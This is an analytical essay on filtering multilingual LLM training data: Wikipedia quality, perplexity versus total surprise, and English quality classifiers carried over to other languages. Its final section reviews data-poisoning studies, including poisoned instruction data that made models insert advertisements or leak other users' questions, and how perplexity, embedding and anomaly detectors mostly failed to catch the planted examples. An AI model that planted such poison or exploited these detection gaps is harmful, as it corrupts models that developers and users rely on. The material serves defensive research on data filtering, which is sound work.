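All the Wikipedia-based filters depend on a language's Wikipedia being good text. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) tested this by cleaning every non-English edition as if it were a web crawl. Removing characters in the wrong script and duplicate and near-duplicate articles cut 29% of articles and 12% of characters.

In the worst cases, removing duplicates deleted most of a Wikipedia edition's articles. Removing exact copies deleted almost 60% of the 33,819 articles in the Yoruba edition, and many of the deleted articles contained only the Yoruba word for "reference". Removing near copies deleted 80% of the about 6.1 million articles in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. An earlier estimate attributed 99% of the Cebuano articles to bots.

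A 5-gram model trained on the raw Cebuano edition would mostly learn the bots' templates. It would give low perplexity to web pages resembling those templates and probably higher perplexity to ordinary Cebuano prose. An earlier study cited in the audit found that the Yoruba Wikipedia appeared to be written by non-native speakers and lacked the necessary accents. Unless the pipeline strips accents before scoring, a model trained on that text could give correctly written Yoruba a high perplexity. These effects are plausible but untested, since Tatariya and colleagues left perplexity filters out of their experiments. A direct test would have speakers choose good web pages, then compare how those pages rank under models trained on the raw and the cleaned Wikipedia.

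A language with little data doesn't always have a bad Wikipedia. The audit put 113 of the lowest-resource languages in its top quality tier, while near copies made up 47% of the Swedish edition and 35% of the Dutch. But the top tier only means that an edition had few copies and little text in the wrong script. The cleaning couldn't reliably detect machine translation, or English articles in editions written in the Latin alphabet.

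There is little reason not to clean large Wikipedia editions before training the scorer, but cleaning very small ones may leave too little text. Tatariya and colleagues trained small models on the raw and cleaned editions of 50 languages and tested them on sorting texts by topic. Most results changed little. Cebuano improved by 12%, but Acehnese got worse by a similar amount. The Acehnese edition had only about 13,000 articles, and cleaning removed more than half of them.

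*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argues that perplexity is slow to compute and unreliable on noisy or unfamiliar text, and proposes a filter that needs no reference model. The filter counts how common each token is in the whole dataset, then uses the mean and spread of those frequencies to pick out odd documents. It ran over 1,000 times faster than a perplexity filter and had the best average score on 20 benchmarks. But its standard of normal text is the dataset itself rather than Wikipedia. In a dataset like the one labelled Dagbani, which was mostly English and German, it could pick out the real Dagbani pages as odd.

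### Surprise per token and over the whole text

Perplexity averages over tokens, so when one model scores several languages, it can be misleadingly low for a language that the tokenizer cuts into many pieces. The alternative is total surprise, which sums −log p over all tokens without dividing by the number of tokens.

In a made-up example, the same model scores a ten-word English sentence and its ten-word translation. The tokenizer keeps each English word whole, and the model gives each one a probability of 1 in 20. The tokenizer splits each word of the translation into three pieces. The model gives the first piece a probability of 1 in 400 and each of the other two, given the pieces before it, a probability of 1 in 2.

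| | English | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 | 30 |
| Total surprise (in nats, the unit for natural logarithms) | 30.0 | 73.8 |
| Average surprise per token | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Perplexity | 20 | 11.7 |

The translation is about two and a half times as surprising as the English over the whole sentence, but less surprising per token. A filter that removed everything with a perplexity above 15 would therefore drop the English and keep the translation.

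Perplexities per token aren't comparable when the text is split differently, but measures whose denominator doesn't depend on the split are. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) credits Sabrina Mielke with stating this general rule in 2019.

*Apples to Apples?* (2026) tested how much the choice of measure matters by comparing 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages with one of five vocabulary sizes, using the same translated texts. Smaller vocabularies, which split text into more tokens, produced lower perplexity regardless of language. Token count had a correlation of −0.93 with perplexity and no significant correlation with total surprise.

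The same problem appeared in BLOOM when the researchers compared Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. BLOOM had little Russian in its training data, yet Russian had the best perplexity of the four because the tokenizer broke it into so many pieces. Only total surprise ranked the languages in line with the amount of training data.

Normalizing perplexity by bytes instead of tokens makes the score depend on the writing system rather than the tokenizer. Khmer characters typically take three bytes each and Latin letters take one, so equally predictable text scores better in Khmer. By this measure, BLOOM scored worst on Chinese, although Chinese had the second-largest share of its training data.

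Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, found a similar contrast while studying why reward models score some languages higher. They measured the surprise of the same answers in 23 languages, all of which they class as high- or mid-resource. On a Llama model, average surprise per token was nearly the same across languages, at 33.5 nats for English and 34.0 for Hebrew. Total surprise was lowest in English and highest in Hebrew, where it was 2.6 times as high. On two other models, the highest total was 3.1 and 1.7 times the lowest.

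If surprise per token is flat, nearly all of the 2.6-fold difference must come from the number of tokens. But something in the calculation looks wrong, because 33 nats per token is much worse than the roughly 11.8 nats that guessing uniformly over Llama's vocabulary would give. The BLOOM comparison is better evidence that the two measures can rank languages differently.

Total surprise isn't a practical replacement for perplexity in a web filter, because it grows with length. A cut-off on the total would remove long articles and keep short fragments. The total can compare languages only when the texts are translations of each other, and in *Apples to Apples?* the rankings became stable only with about 500 sentences. Zhou and colleagues worked with translated answers and used the total for analysis, not filtering.

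CCNet, ROOTS, CulturaX, WanJuanSiLu and BhashaKritika all filter or sort text by per-token perplexity. CCNet and CulturaX mostly avoid the problem of comparing perplexity across languages because they use a separate scoring model and cut-off for each language. The risk is greater when one model and one threshold are applied to a mixed-language dataset, as can happen when a developer uses perplexity to look for poisoned examples. Text in an unfamiliar language may then look anomalous or unusually normal, depending on how many tokens the tokenizer splits it into.

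## English quality classifiers applied to other languages

A Wikipedia-based perplexity score mostly reflects how fluent and encyclopedia-like a page is. Since 2024, many developers have added quality classifiers, such as the English-only FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, to judge the content too. Several teams have since tried this approach in other languages. Where data is plentiful, models trained on the text these classifiers select usually perform better than models trained on text filtered only by rules. Hardly anyone has trained a model to test this for languages with little data.

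### What the English classifiers reward

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how FineWeb-Edu was built by scoring 15 trillion tokens of English web text for educational value and keeping 1.3 trillion. The classifier was trained on grades of 0 to 5 that Llama 3 gave to about 450,000 pages. Under the grading prompt, a page earns its first point for some basic information on an educational topic. It earns a third if it is coherent and introduces ideas from the school curriculum, and a fourth if it resembles a textbook chapter at a level no higher than grade school. To earn the fifth, it must contain nothing too complex for that level.

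Models trained on the selected pages did much better on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on ARC, a set of school science questions. Idahl and colleagues note that the selection favours pages on education, history and science over those on entertainment, business and travel, and that a closely reasoned legal analysis may score badly because it isn't laid out for teaching.

In *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) used a different standard. They trained a fastText classifier on short word sequences to tell good examples from ordinary web pages. The good examples were mostly questions or instructions with clear answers, including posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. For models with 7 billion parameters, MMLU accuracy ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the details of the filter. Human judgements of quality helped little in finding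 good training text. So speakers of a language can notice when a filter deletes good prose, but their ratings may not predict which pages train the best model.

Neither classifier can be applied directly to a page in Thai. DCLM's, for instance, depends on English words and word pairs, almost none of which appear in Thai text.

### Whose writing counts as good

Even within English, filters can favour some writers over others. GPT-3's developers filtered Common Crawl with a classifier trained with Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit as examples of good text. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) rebuilt this filter and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher.

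A year earlier, in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Jesse Dodge and colleagues had examined C4, an English dataset whose filter drops any page containing a word on a blocklist. They found that the blocklist removed text in African American English and Hispanic-aligned English at much higher rates than text in white-aligned English. A blocklist is cruder than a quality classifier, but it can also remove people's writing because of their dialect.

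Both studies predate FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, and neither covers languages other than English. An English standard could do further damage in those languages. Reports on village council meetings don't look like textbook chapters in any language, but in a small language they may be a large part of what native speakers have written online. A classifier could also mistake a regional spelling for an error. The argument for applying English classifiers to other languages is that much of what makes text useful, such as clear explanations or facts instead of menu items, doesn't depend on the language.

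### Separate classifiers or shared judges

An alternative to using English classifiers is to train a new classifier for each language. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) did this for 20 languages, and the selected text was released as FineWeb2-HQ. For each language, the researchers collected up to 80,000 good examples from exam questions, chat conversations and instruction data, and an equal number of random FineWeb2 pages. They used XLM-RoBERTa, an open model covering 100 languages, to convert the start of each text into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its content. They then trained a small neural network on these embeddings to separate the good examples from the random pages.

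The classifiers were trained on a mixture of good examples, including an exam collection whose German part consisted mostly of driving-licence questions. Across the five languages tested, classifiers trained only on this collection selected worse training data than was available without a classifier. Classifiers trained on the full mixture did best, and models trained on the data they selected matched the MMLU scores of ordinary FineWeb2 models after as little as 15% of the training.

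Some of the good examples used to train the classifiers were benchmark questions, so the classifiers might have picked out pages containing test answers. Messmer and colleagues removed pages that shared 13-word sequences with the English and French tests, and training on their selection still gave better results than training on unfiltered text. This rules out copied questions as the main explanation, but the improvement could still come from a general preference for text that resembles exams.

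*Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack et al., 2025) instead applied one English standard to 35 European languages. In its system, JQL, three large language models graded 14 million pages using FineWeb-Edu's original English prompt and answered in English. Small classifiers on top of a multilingual embedding model then learned to reproduce the grades. Ali and colleagues reasoned that a model may understand a language well enough to grade pages in it even if it writes the language badly.

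FineWeb2-HQ selects from pages that have already passed FineWeb2's rules, while JQL replaces those rules. Averaged over 13 languages, JQL's more lenient setting kept 4.8% more tokens than the rules did and still improved benchmark results by about 4%, while its stricter setting kept 15.8% fewer tokens and improved results by about 7%. The rules were therefore deleting useful pages, at least for these languages. Neither team tested its data against the other's.

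JQL's check against human judgement used 511 English pages, which fifteen annotators graded and which were then machine-translated into the other 35 languages. The check therefore shows whether a judge can recognise a good English page translated into a smaller language such as Maltese, but not whether it can judge pages by Maltese writers. Even on this easier test, the small classifiers did noticeably worse in Irish, Maltese and Basque, probably because the embedding model had seen little of those languages. They did about as well in Arabic, Thai and Chinese as in the European languages, although the classifiers themselves hadn't been trained on any of the three.

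### English scores carried over by translation

Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of whether English standards transfer, in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*. They took a random 0.1% of FineWeb2's text in its 100 largest languages, about 5 million documents, and had a language model translate it into English with instructions to keep the style, layout and typos. They scored the translations with the original FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, then trained a small network to predict each score from an embedding of the untranslated page, so the finished classifier needs no translation.

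Sabolčec and colleagues translated pages into English partly to keep the variety of the multilingual web. If they had translated graded English pages into other languages instead, the classifier would have learned from English content. Their method may also remove signs of dialect before scoring, since Bavarian and standard German pages can come out as similar English. That could protect dialect writers, unless the translator handles dialect badly and produces text that scores poorly. The team didn't test dialects.

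They then trained models on the top 10% of pages in each language. They trained the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, from scratch on English and 20 other languages. The two larger models were already partly trained, and they used the selected data, in all available languages, only for the last part of training. The table shows average scores over nine benchmarks.

| Selection method | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
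|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.385 | 0.440 | 0.528 |
| FineWeb2-HQ | 0.409 | 0.450 | 0.530 |
| One FineWeb2-HQ-style classifier for over 100 languages | 0.412 | 0.451 | 0.534 |
| Adapted FineWeb-Edu | 0.414 | 0.450 | 0.532 |
| Adapted DCLM | 0.409 | 0.453 | 0.534 |

The adapted classifiers do about as well as those trained on examples in each language, and at the two smaller model sizes all of them clearly beat the rules. A version of adapted FineWeb-Edu trained only on English pages also beat the rules at 1 billion parameters. Its only information about the other languages came from its embedding model, which covers over 1,800 combinations of language and script.

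The averages overstate the gain for those other languages, because three of the nine benchmarks are English tests. For the 1-billion-parameter model, adapted FineWeb-Edu raised the average on the English tests from 0.416 to 0.470, but on the six multilingual tests only from 0.369 to 0.386. Over half of the overall gain therefore comes from English, where the effect of FineWeb-Edu was already known.

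*MuRating* (2025) describes a similar method for 17 languages. It combines several English classifiers by comparing documents in pairs, then uses translation to train a multilingual scorer on the combined ratings. Models of 1.2 and 7 billion parameters trained on the data it selected had higher average accuracy than models trained on data selected by FineWeb2-HQ or DCLM. Sabolčec and colleagues couldn't include it in their comparison because its code, data and classifier weights aren't public.

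### A Nordic classifier for French

English may be a special case, since language models perform best in it. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, tested transfer without English. They trained a FineWeb2-HQ-style classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic, then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the 10% of French pages that the classifier scored highest.

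The model trained on pages chosen by the Nordic classifier averaged 0.415 on French benchmarks, compared with 0.409 for one trained on pages chosen by a French classifier and 0.395 for one trained on unfiltered pages. The Nordic classifier's 0.6-point lead over the French one is within the noise, because retraining the French classifier on a different random sample of examples lowered its result by 0.8 points. The French classifier also had a slightly better average rank across the benchmarks. The Nordic classifier's lead of about 2 points over no filtering is harder to attribute to chance.

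The Nordic languages are related to French and share many loanwords with it, so Turki and colleagues go too far when they argue that the Nordic classifier can't have relied on surface patterns because the languages have no vocabulary or grammar in common. The classifier also takes its input from XLM-RoBERTa, an embedding model whose training data included French. The experiment shows that a quality classifier needs no French examples if its embedding model was already trained on French. It is weak evidence about languages that barely appear in the embedding model's training data.

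It is also unclear which features the classifier detects. Its good examples come from the same few collections in every language, and the paper acknowledges that it may be picking up Wikipedia formatting or question-and-answer templates. This is more likely given that the largest collection supplies exactly 3,572,365 examples in Khmer, Welsh, Icelandic and many other languages, which are almost certainly translations of a single set. A classifier can learn the features of that set from Icelandic and find them again in French. It may still be a useful filter, as the benchmark results suggest, but its examples of good Khmer are then mostly translated text.

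Surprisingly, a classifier trained on Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Romanian and Catalan agreed less with the French classifier (rank correlation 0.71) than the Nordic one did (0.88). Turki and colleagues suggest that closely related grammar interferes. But the two classifiers also used different collections of good examples. On the same collection as the 0.71 result, a Romance classifier that included French reached only 0.78, while a Nordic one reached 0.88. Leaving out French therefore accounts for less than half of the gap.

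### Similar rankings, different levels

The Nordic classifier scored 90% of French pages below 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The French classifier's corresponding figure was also low, at 0.045. Keeping the top 10% of pages from each classifier removes the effect of this difference, because each classifier then has its own cut-off.

A fixed cut-off, for which 0.5 is an obvious choice with a yes-or-no classifier, would have given a very different result. Turki and colleagues report that the Nordic classifier scored one page at 0.35 and ranked it about 8.3 millionth among more than 330 million. A cut-off of 0.5 would therefore have kept less than 2.5% of the French pages. It would also have removed over 90% of them under the French classifier, so low scores alone don't show that a classifier is being applied to a foreign language.

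Sabolčec and colleagues provide more direct evidence by applying one classifier to several languages. They compared its scores on ordinary web pages and on encyclopedia articles written by a language model. In languages missing from its training data, the classifier still ranked the articles above the web pages, but it scored both lower than in languages it was trained on. A single threshold chosen on English would therefore remove more text in these languages, even if the text were equally good.

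JQL found that scores differ between judges as they do between languages. Its Gemma-based classifier gave the highest scores, followed by the Mistral-based and Llama-based ones, though their rankings agreed closely (rank correlations above 0.87). A fixed cutoff, such as keeping everything graded 3 or more, would select very different amounts of text depending on the judge, so Ali and colleagues set a percentile cutoff for each classifier.

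Percentiles computed separately for each language don't reflect real differences in quality between languages. Idahl and colleagues compared FineWeb2 text in six European languages and found that the languages differed most in how commercial and informative the pages were, and less in educational value.

### How much to keep

The usual practice of keeping 10% of the data comes from work on English. Messmer and colleagues used their best classifier to compare keeping 10%, 15% and 20% of the data for Chinese, German and French, and 10% did slightly better than 15%. They kept 56% of the Arabic data and 65% of the Danish data because a stricter filter would have left too little text for the planned training run.

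The gains in Arabic and Danish were smaller. A filter that keeps most of the pages can't change the data much, even with a perfect ranking, so the smaller gains don't necessarily mean that the classifiers work less well in those languages.

Turki and colleagues compared a single classifier trained on many languages with separate ones. The table shows average benchmark scores for models with 1 billion parameters.

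| Language | Share of pages kept by the classifiers | No classifier | Classifier for that language | Classifier for many languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 10% | 0.402 | 0.419 | 0.424 |
| Spanish | 10% | 0.364 | 0.375 | 0.386 |
| French | 10% | 0.395 | 0.409 | 0.406 |
| Arabic | 56% | 0.371 | 0.371 | 0.376 |

They also tried keeping 15% of pages instead of 10%. With the multilingual classifier, this raised the French average from 0.406 to 0.421 and the Spanish average from 0.386 to 0.390. The Spanish difference is too small to mean much. The 1.5-point French gain is larger than the 0.8-point effect of resampling the classifier's examples, but about a third of it comes from one benchmark, XWinograd, whose score had moved by 6 points in that resampling test.

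Stricter filtering did not improve the Arabic results. Keeping 20% of the data with the same classifier gave a score of 0.371 and keeping 10% gave 0.370, slightly below the 0.376 for keeping 56% and about level with using no classifier. The smaller selections were too short for the full training run, so the model saw the 20% selection five times and the 10% selection ten times. The test therefore can't separate the effect of stricter selection from the effect of more repetition. The result is still useful to developers with little text, who can't filter strictly without repeating data, but it doesn't show that the classifier ranks Arabic pages badly.

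Even at 56%, the evidence that a classifier helps in Arabic is weak. The Arabic classifier did no better than random selection, and retraining it on a different sample changed the average by about 0.3 points. The best result, from the multilingual classifier, was only about half a point above no filtering.

### Local content

If filtering by English notions of quality removes local content, models trained on the filtered text should do worse on questions about local matters. INCLUDE, a benchmark of exam questions from many countries, comes closest to testing this. In experiments by Turki and colleagues, classifiers raised INCLUDE scores in French and Spanish, and slightly in Chinese. In Arabic, the dedicated classifier lowered the score from 0.303 to 0.268, and a retrained copy lowered it to 0.284. The multilingual classifier left it almost unchanged, at 0.304.

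INCLUDE is a lenient test here because its questions were among the classifiers' good examples. Text that resembles regional exams should therefore score well, but local news and gossip don't have this advantage. When Turki and colleagues kept 15% of pages instead of 10%, the French INCLUDE score rose from 0.422 to 0.473, the largest rise on any French benchmark, which suggests that a strict filter also removes some regional knowledge.

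Sabolčec and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter model on CulturalBench, which measures knowledge of customs and daily life in different countries. The model scored 0.616 with adapted FineWeb-Edu, 0.614 with the FineWeb2-HQ-style classifier for over 100 languages, and 0.593 with the version of adapted FineWeb-Edu trained only on English. They conclude that the adaptation does not in itself add regional or cultural bias if the English classifier and the embedding model are unbiased.

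This comparison can't show whether quality filtering itself reduces cultural knowledge, because it includes no model trained only on rule-filtered text. Some of the country results also appear to rest on very few questions. Brazil's scores were all either 0.36 or 0.40, which would be consistent with a 25-question set in which one answer changed.

Individual pages show more clearly what the classifiers discard. Turki and colleagues retrained some classifiers with harder negative examples, which were fluent pages that an earlier classifier had ranked in the upper middle. One was a notice page from a French primary school, with pupil numbers and a newspaper collection. Teaching the French classifier to reject such pages raised its benchmark average from 0.409 to 0.417, again within the noise. The Romance classifier without French moved a psalm from near the bottom of the ranking to near the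 top and pushed down a report on a French sprinter at the world championships. A school notice may be worth little to a model that has hundreds of millions of other French pages, but in a language with a few thousand pages, it could be one of the few examples of how people write about everyday life.

### Languages without model tests

The evidence for transfer is much weaker for low-resource languages. The 1-billion-parameter models in these studies were trained on languages such as French, Chinese, Arabic and Danish. Sabolčec and colleagues trained larger models on text in all FineWeb2 languages, but small languages made up a tiny part of that text and few benchmarks cover them. For languages below the top 20, the team compared scores instead.

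The comparison with encyclopedia articles covered eight languages, including Kazakh, Assamese and Basque. The test is easy because the articles are polished, neatly formatted and about famous subjects such as the Taj Mahal or Albert Einstein. A classifier could pass it and still be unable to distinguish a good Assamese news page from a bad one.

For languages outside the top 100, Sabolčec and colleagues had three language models grade web pages with FineWeb-Edu's prompt and compared the grades with their classifier's scores. The correlations were positive, except for one model's grades in Asháninka, a language of Peru, and another's in Hote, a language of Papua New Guinea. But nobody checked how well the models understood these languages. Grades and scores could correlate because both depend on headings, numbers and familiar names, and much of the text in such languages comes from Bible sites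 anyway. Speakers would need to grade the same pages to settle whether this explains the correlations.

This matters even in a larger language such as Danish. The team prints only one graded page in full, a Danish article about a garden shrub, which one of the judges gave 3 out of 5 and called clear and coherent. The page is almost certainly a machine translation, because it is full of word-for-word renderings from English and contains the broken remains of an English possessive "'s". The prompt is about educational content, which survived the translation. If machine-translated pages make up a larger share of the text in low-resource languages, a filter with this standard could fill their top 10% with translated English.

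Mislabelled pages add to the problem because a classifier that gives lower scores in languages it wasn't trained on will tend to rank stray English pages above pages actually in the target language. If a label is as contaminated as FineWeb2's Moroccan Arabic, keeping only the top-scoring 10% of pages could remove most of those actually in the language.

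## Outlier filters against poisoned instruction data

Some developers also filter training data for security. Instruction data often comes from outside vendors, contractors or users who share their conversations, and a malicious contributor can plant examples that train harmful behaviour into the model. The developer rarely knows what the planted examples look like, so one defence is to remove anything unusual. But in a mostly English dataset, a few hundred legitimate Khmer examples may also look unusual.

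A model can pick up bad behaviour from very few examples. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 10,000 instruction examples, 25 of which were poisoned. The model then inserted advertisements for a fictitious company into 69% of its summaries of product reviews. A smaller model trained on its answers did so in 77% of summaries. Both models did about as well as clean ones on standard exam questions, so routine testing would have missed the problem.

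### Three measures of oddness

With a perplexity filter, the developer removes the examples with the highest perplexity or has a person inspect them. This helps against poisoning only if the planted text is clumsier than the legitimate text.

A loss filter uses the model's own training error. In instruction tuning, the loss for a request p with answer r is usually

$$\ell(p,r)=-\sum_{i}\log f(r_i\mid p,\,r_{<i})$$

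where f is the probability that the model gives to the answer's i-th token, r_i, after the request and the earlier tokens. Dividing this sum by the number of tokens and taking the exponential gives the answer's perplexity. A loss filter is therefore close to a perplexity filter that uses the model in training as its scorer. Without the division, the loss is the answer's total surprise, which grows with length. A high loss can also just mean that the model knows the language poorly.

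An embedding filter measures how far an example's embedding lies from a reference, which may be the bulk of the dataset or a few examples the defender already knows are bad.

### What the filters caught

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) tested whether perplexity could reveal poisoned examples in the training data of a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They planted 50 poisoned examples among the training sentences, ranked all 6,970 by perplexity under GPT-2, and inspected them from the highest down. The first 622, about 9% of the data, included 18 of the 50. A random 622 would have included four or five, so perplexity helped somewhat. But the other 604 sentences were clean, and many had high perplexity only because their English was complex.

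Embedding distance did better, finding 42 of the 50 within the first 1,555 sentences. But this method measured the distance to test sentences the poisoned classifier had misclassified, all of which contained the attacker's target phrase, so a defender who doesn't know that phrase can't use it.

Filtering out high-perplexity answers would not have worked against the advertisements. Chaudhari and colleagues scored the answers with a larger model and found an average perplexity of 7.8 for the poisoned ones and 14.1 for the clean ones, so such a filter would mostly have removed clean answers. Removing low-perplexity answers instead would discard the most fluent honest answers, and possibly most of the text in a language that the tokenizer splits into short, predictable pieces. The team also had an LLM judge rate examples for bias from 1 to 10, but it gave poisoned and clean examples indistinguishable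 scores.

More elaborate detectors haven't solved the problem. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 clean ones about mathematics. The poisoned examples made the trained model more likely to reveal other contributors' questions. Furukawa and Oprea ran three anomaly detectors on the requests, the answers, and both together. CVDD learns vectors that describe normal text, DATE learns from prediction tasks on words and whole sequences, and SIK works on transformed embeddings. Each detector flagged the most unusual 2% of the examples left after deduplication. The table shows the share of poisoned examples each one found.

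| Detector | Requests only | Answers only | Requests and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0% | 38.8% | 14.3% |
| DATE | 40.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SIK | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |

Five of the nine settings found no poisoned requests. DATE found 40% of them, but that figure overstates its performance, because only 2% of the requests it flagged were poisoned. Both figures can be correct only if very few distinct poisoned requests remained after deduplication, perhaps five, of which DATE found two.

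CVDD applied to the answers gave the best result, with an F1 of 0.378. It found about 38 poisoned examples and flagged about 65 clean ones. An LLM judge that checked each example for relevance, safety and privacy did no better than random selection. It found about four poisoned examples and flagged about 230 clean ones.

These three studies show that whether text is unusual can be almost unrelated to whether it is poisoned. In that case, a stricter filter removes more clean data for little extra protection. None of the studies tested a high-loss filter, and because their results come from different attacks, they don't show that detectors got worse between 2020 and 2026.

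### What a filter might cost a small language

No published study appears to have counted how many clean non-English examples these defences remove. *TuBA* (2024), one of two related studies of multilingual poisoning, poisoned instruction data and tested defences across 12 languages, but measured how often the attack still worked. Further training on clean examples helped in only a few languages. CleanGen, which deletes no training data, worked almost perfectly in all 12, but it needs a second model trained on a dataset known to be clean.

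*Backdoor Attack on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) tested two filters on translation data that included Malay and Javanese. One filter used language-identification confidence, and the other used embeddings to check whether the two sentences in a pair matched. Each removed the lowest-scoring 20% of pairs. For most kinds of poison, more than 90% of the planted pairs survived, compared with 80% of the clean ones, so removing 20% of pairs at random would have caught more poisoned pairs. Two kinds of poison survived less often, at rates of 51% and 76%. The study didn't report how many clean pairs the filters removed in each language.

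The harm to a small language is therefore a prediction, which the made-up perplexities from the background section can illustrate. Suppose that a dataset of 10,000 examples contains 9,690 clean ones in English, 300 clean ones in a second language and 10 poisoned ones in fluent English. The poisoned examples score like other English, and the developer uses the earlier log-perplexity cut-off of 3.64, which removes the 10% of English examples with the highest perplexity.

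| Examples | In the dataset | Removed by one cut-off at 3.64 | Removed by a 10% cut in each language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, English | 9,690 | 969 | 969 |
| Clean, second language | 300 | 229 | 30 |
| Poisoned, English | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The single cut-off removes about 1,200 examples to catch one that is poisoned. The second language's share of the dataset shrinks as before, while the poison's share stays at about 0.1%. Cutting 10% within each language removes 199 fewer clean examples and catches just as much of this poison.

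Other assumptions change the numbers a lot. If the planted text were as clumsy as in the 2020 test, the cut-off would catch about four of the ten. If its perplexity were as far below that of clean text as in the advertising test, the filter would most likely catch none. If the second language's average log-perplexity were 2.5 instead of 4.0, the same cut-off would remove only about 3 of its 300 examples. This might happen if the tokenizer splits the language's words into many predictable pieces.

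Embedding filters are harder to predict. If the embedding model groups texts by meaning, a Khmer recipe will lie near English recipes and look normal. If it groups them partly by language, the Khmer examples may form a small cluster far from the centre of the dataset. A detector that measures distance from the centre would flag the whole cluster, but one that compares each example with its nearest neighbours might flag none of it.

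One security argument favours the single cut-off. In the translation study, poison planted in one language pair also affected others, so a developer can't ignore planted text in a small language. If the ten poisoned examples were in the second language, the single cut-off would remove about eight of them, and the separate cut-offs only one. But the single cut-off would also remove three quarters of all examples in that language, most of them clean, and it would still miss nearly all the fluent poison in English.

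### Fitting the detector within each language

*DCAD-2000* shows how a detector can judge each language by its own standard. Its developers wanted to clean web text and didn't test it against poisoning, but the method carries over. It describes each document with eight numbers:

- the number of words
- the share of repeated character sequences
- the share of repeated words
- the share of special characters, such as punctuation and emojis
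- the share of stopwords
- the share of words on a list of toxic or profane terms
- GlotLID's confidence in the language label
- the perplexity under a small model trained on that language's Wikipedia

The pipeline rescales each number by its mean and standard deviation, then runs an algorithm called Isolation Forest. This builds many random trees. Each tree picks one of the eight numbers at random, splits the documents at a random value, and repeats this within each part until every document is alone. An odd document, such as one with ten times the usual share of emojis, tends to end up alone after a few splits. A typical one takes many more. The score is

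$$\phi(x)=2^{-h(x)/c(n)},\qquad c(n)=2H(n-1)-\frac{2(n-1)}{n}$$

where h(x) is the average number of splits needed to isolate document x, c(n) is the number expected for a tree of n documents, and H(i) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i. With 256 documents, c(n) is about 10.2. A document that is alone after four splits scores 0.76, and one that takes twelve scores 0.44.

The developers used the default settings of scikit-learn, a standard software library, for every language. Those defaults remove documents that score above 0.5, so the share removed can vary with the data. The developers appear to have fitted the detector to one language at a time, since the paper illustrates it on a Chinese corpus alone and the published files are sorted by language.

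Removal rates differ between languages, but not simply according to size. The percentages below come from the dataset's document counts before and after cleaning.

| Language | Documents before cleaning | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.41 billion | 7% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 785 million | 9% |
| Swahili (two labels combined) | 13.3 million | 14% |
| Sinhala | 11.0 million | 10% |
| Burmese | 6.3 million | 7% |
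| Amharic | 5.2 million | 6% |
| Khmer | 5.1 million | 7% |
| Yoruba | 1.2 million | 9% |
| Lingala | 142,000 | 6% |
| Quechua | 138,000 | 17% |

No language in the table loses close to the 76% in the made-up example. This supports fitting the filter separately for each language, although most of the text had already been through other filters, and the rates don't show whether the removed documents were bad.

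An early version of the paper tested the cleaned text by using it to further train a 1-billion-parameter model in nine languages. The detector beat fixed thresholds in eight of them and tied in Telugu. In Swahili, accuracy was 0.08 with uncleaned text, 0.13 with thresholds and 0.29 with the detector. In French, the corresponding figures were 0.11, 0.23 and 0.35.

These gains are surprisingly large, given that the finished dataset leaves out only about 7% of its French documents. Removing so little seems unlikely to triple a model's score, so something else may have differed between the training runs. The choice of algorithm also mattered. Three other anomaly detectors, given the same eight numbers, brought the Swahili score to between 0.19 and 0.25.

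### When a language has a few hundred examples

Web datasets usually have thousands of documents even in small languages, but an instruction dataset may have only 300 examples in such a language. That is still enough for the basic statistics. If a developer sets a cut-off at the top 10% of 300 examples, it will usually remove between about 7% and 13% of new data of the same kind. Isolation Forest also works on small samples, because scikit-learn by default builds each tree from at most 256 documents, however large the dataset is.

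The eight measurements are a bigger problem. *DCAD-2000* trains a perplexity model only if a language's Wikipedia has at least 10,000 good sentences. Every document in the remaining languages gets the same perplexity, 500, so the score can't help the detector find outliers among them. Language-identification confidence is also least reliable in small languages, and stopword lists can be wrong, like the Dagbani list that was full of English words. Several of the ratios mean little on short text, since a single repeated word makes a large difference in an eight-word request.

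Like a per-language threshold, the detector needs correct language labels. If most of the 300 examples labeled as a given language are actually in English, the examples that are in that language become the outliers.

Planted examples are harder to isolate when the detector is fitted to a small dataset. Suppose again that there are ten, and that they resemble one another. In the full dataset of 10,000, a tree built on 256 examples would contain an average of 0.26 of them. Most trees would contain none, and the rest would usually contain just one, which the tree would isolate quickly if it were unusual. If all ten are in the second language and the developer fits the detector to that language's 310 examples, an average tree contains about eight. The tree then has to separate them from one another as well as from the clean examples, which lowers their anomaly scores. With so few clean examples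 for comparison, the detector can treat the planted ones as normal.

The detector produces a result even for the smallest group in *DCAD-2000*, which contains 74 documents in the Limbu script, used in Nepal and north-eastern India. It removed 15 of them, but only someone who reads the script could judge whether those were the worst 15.

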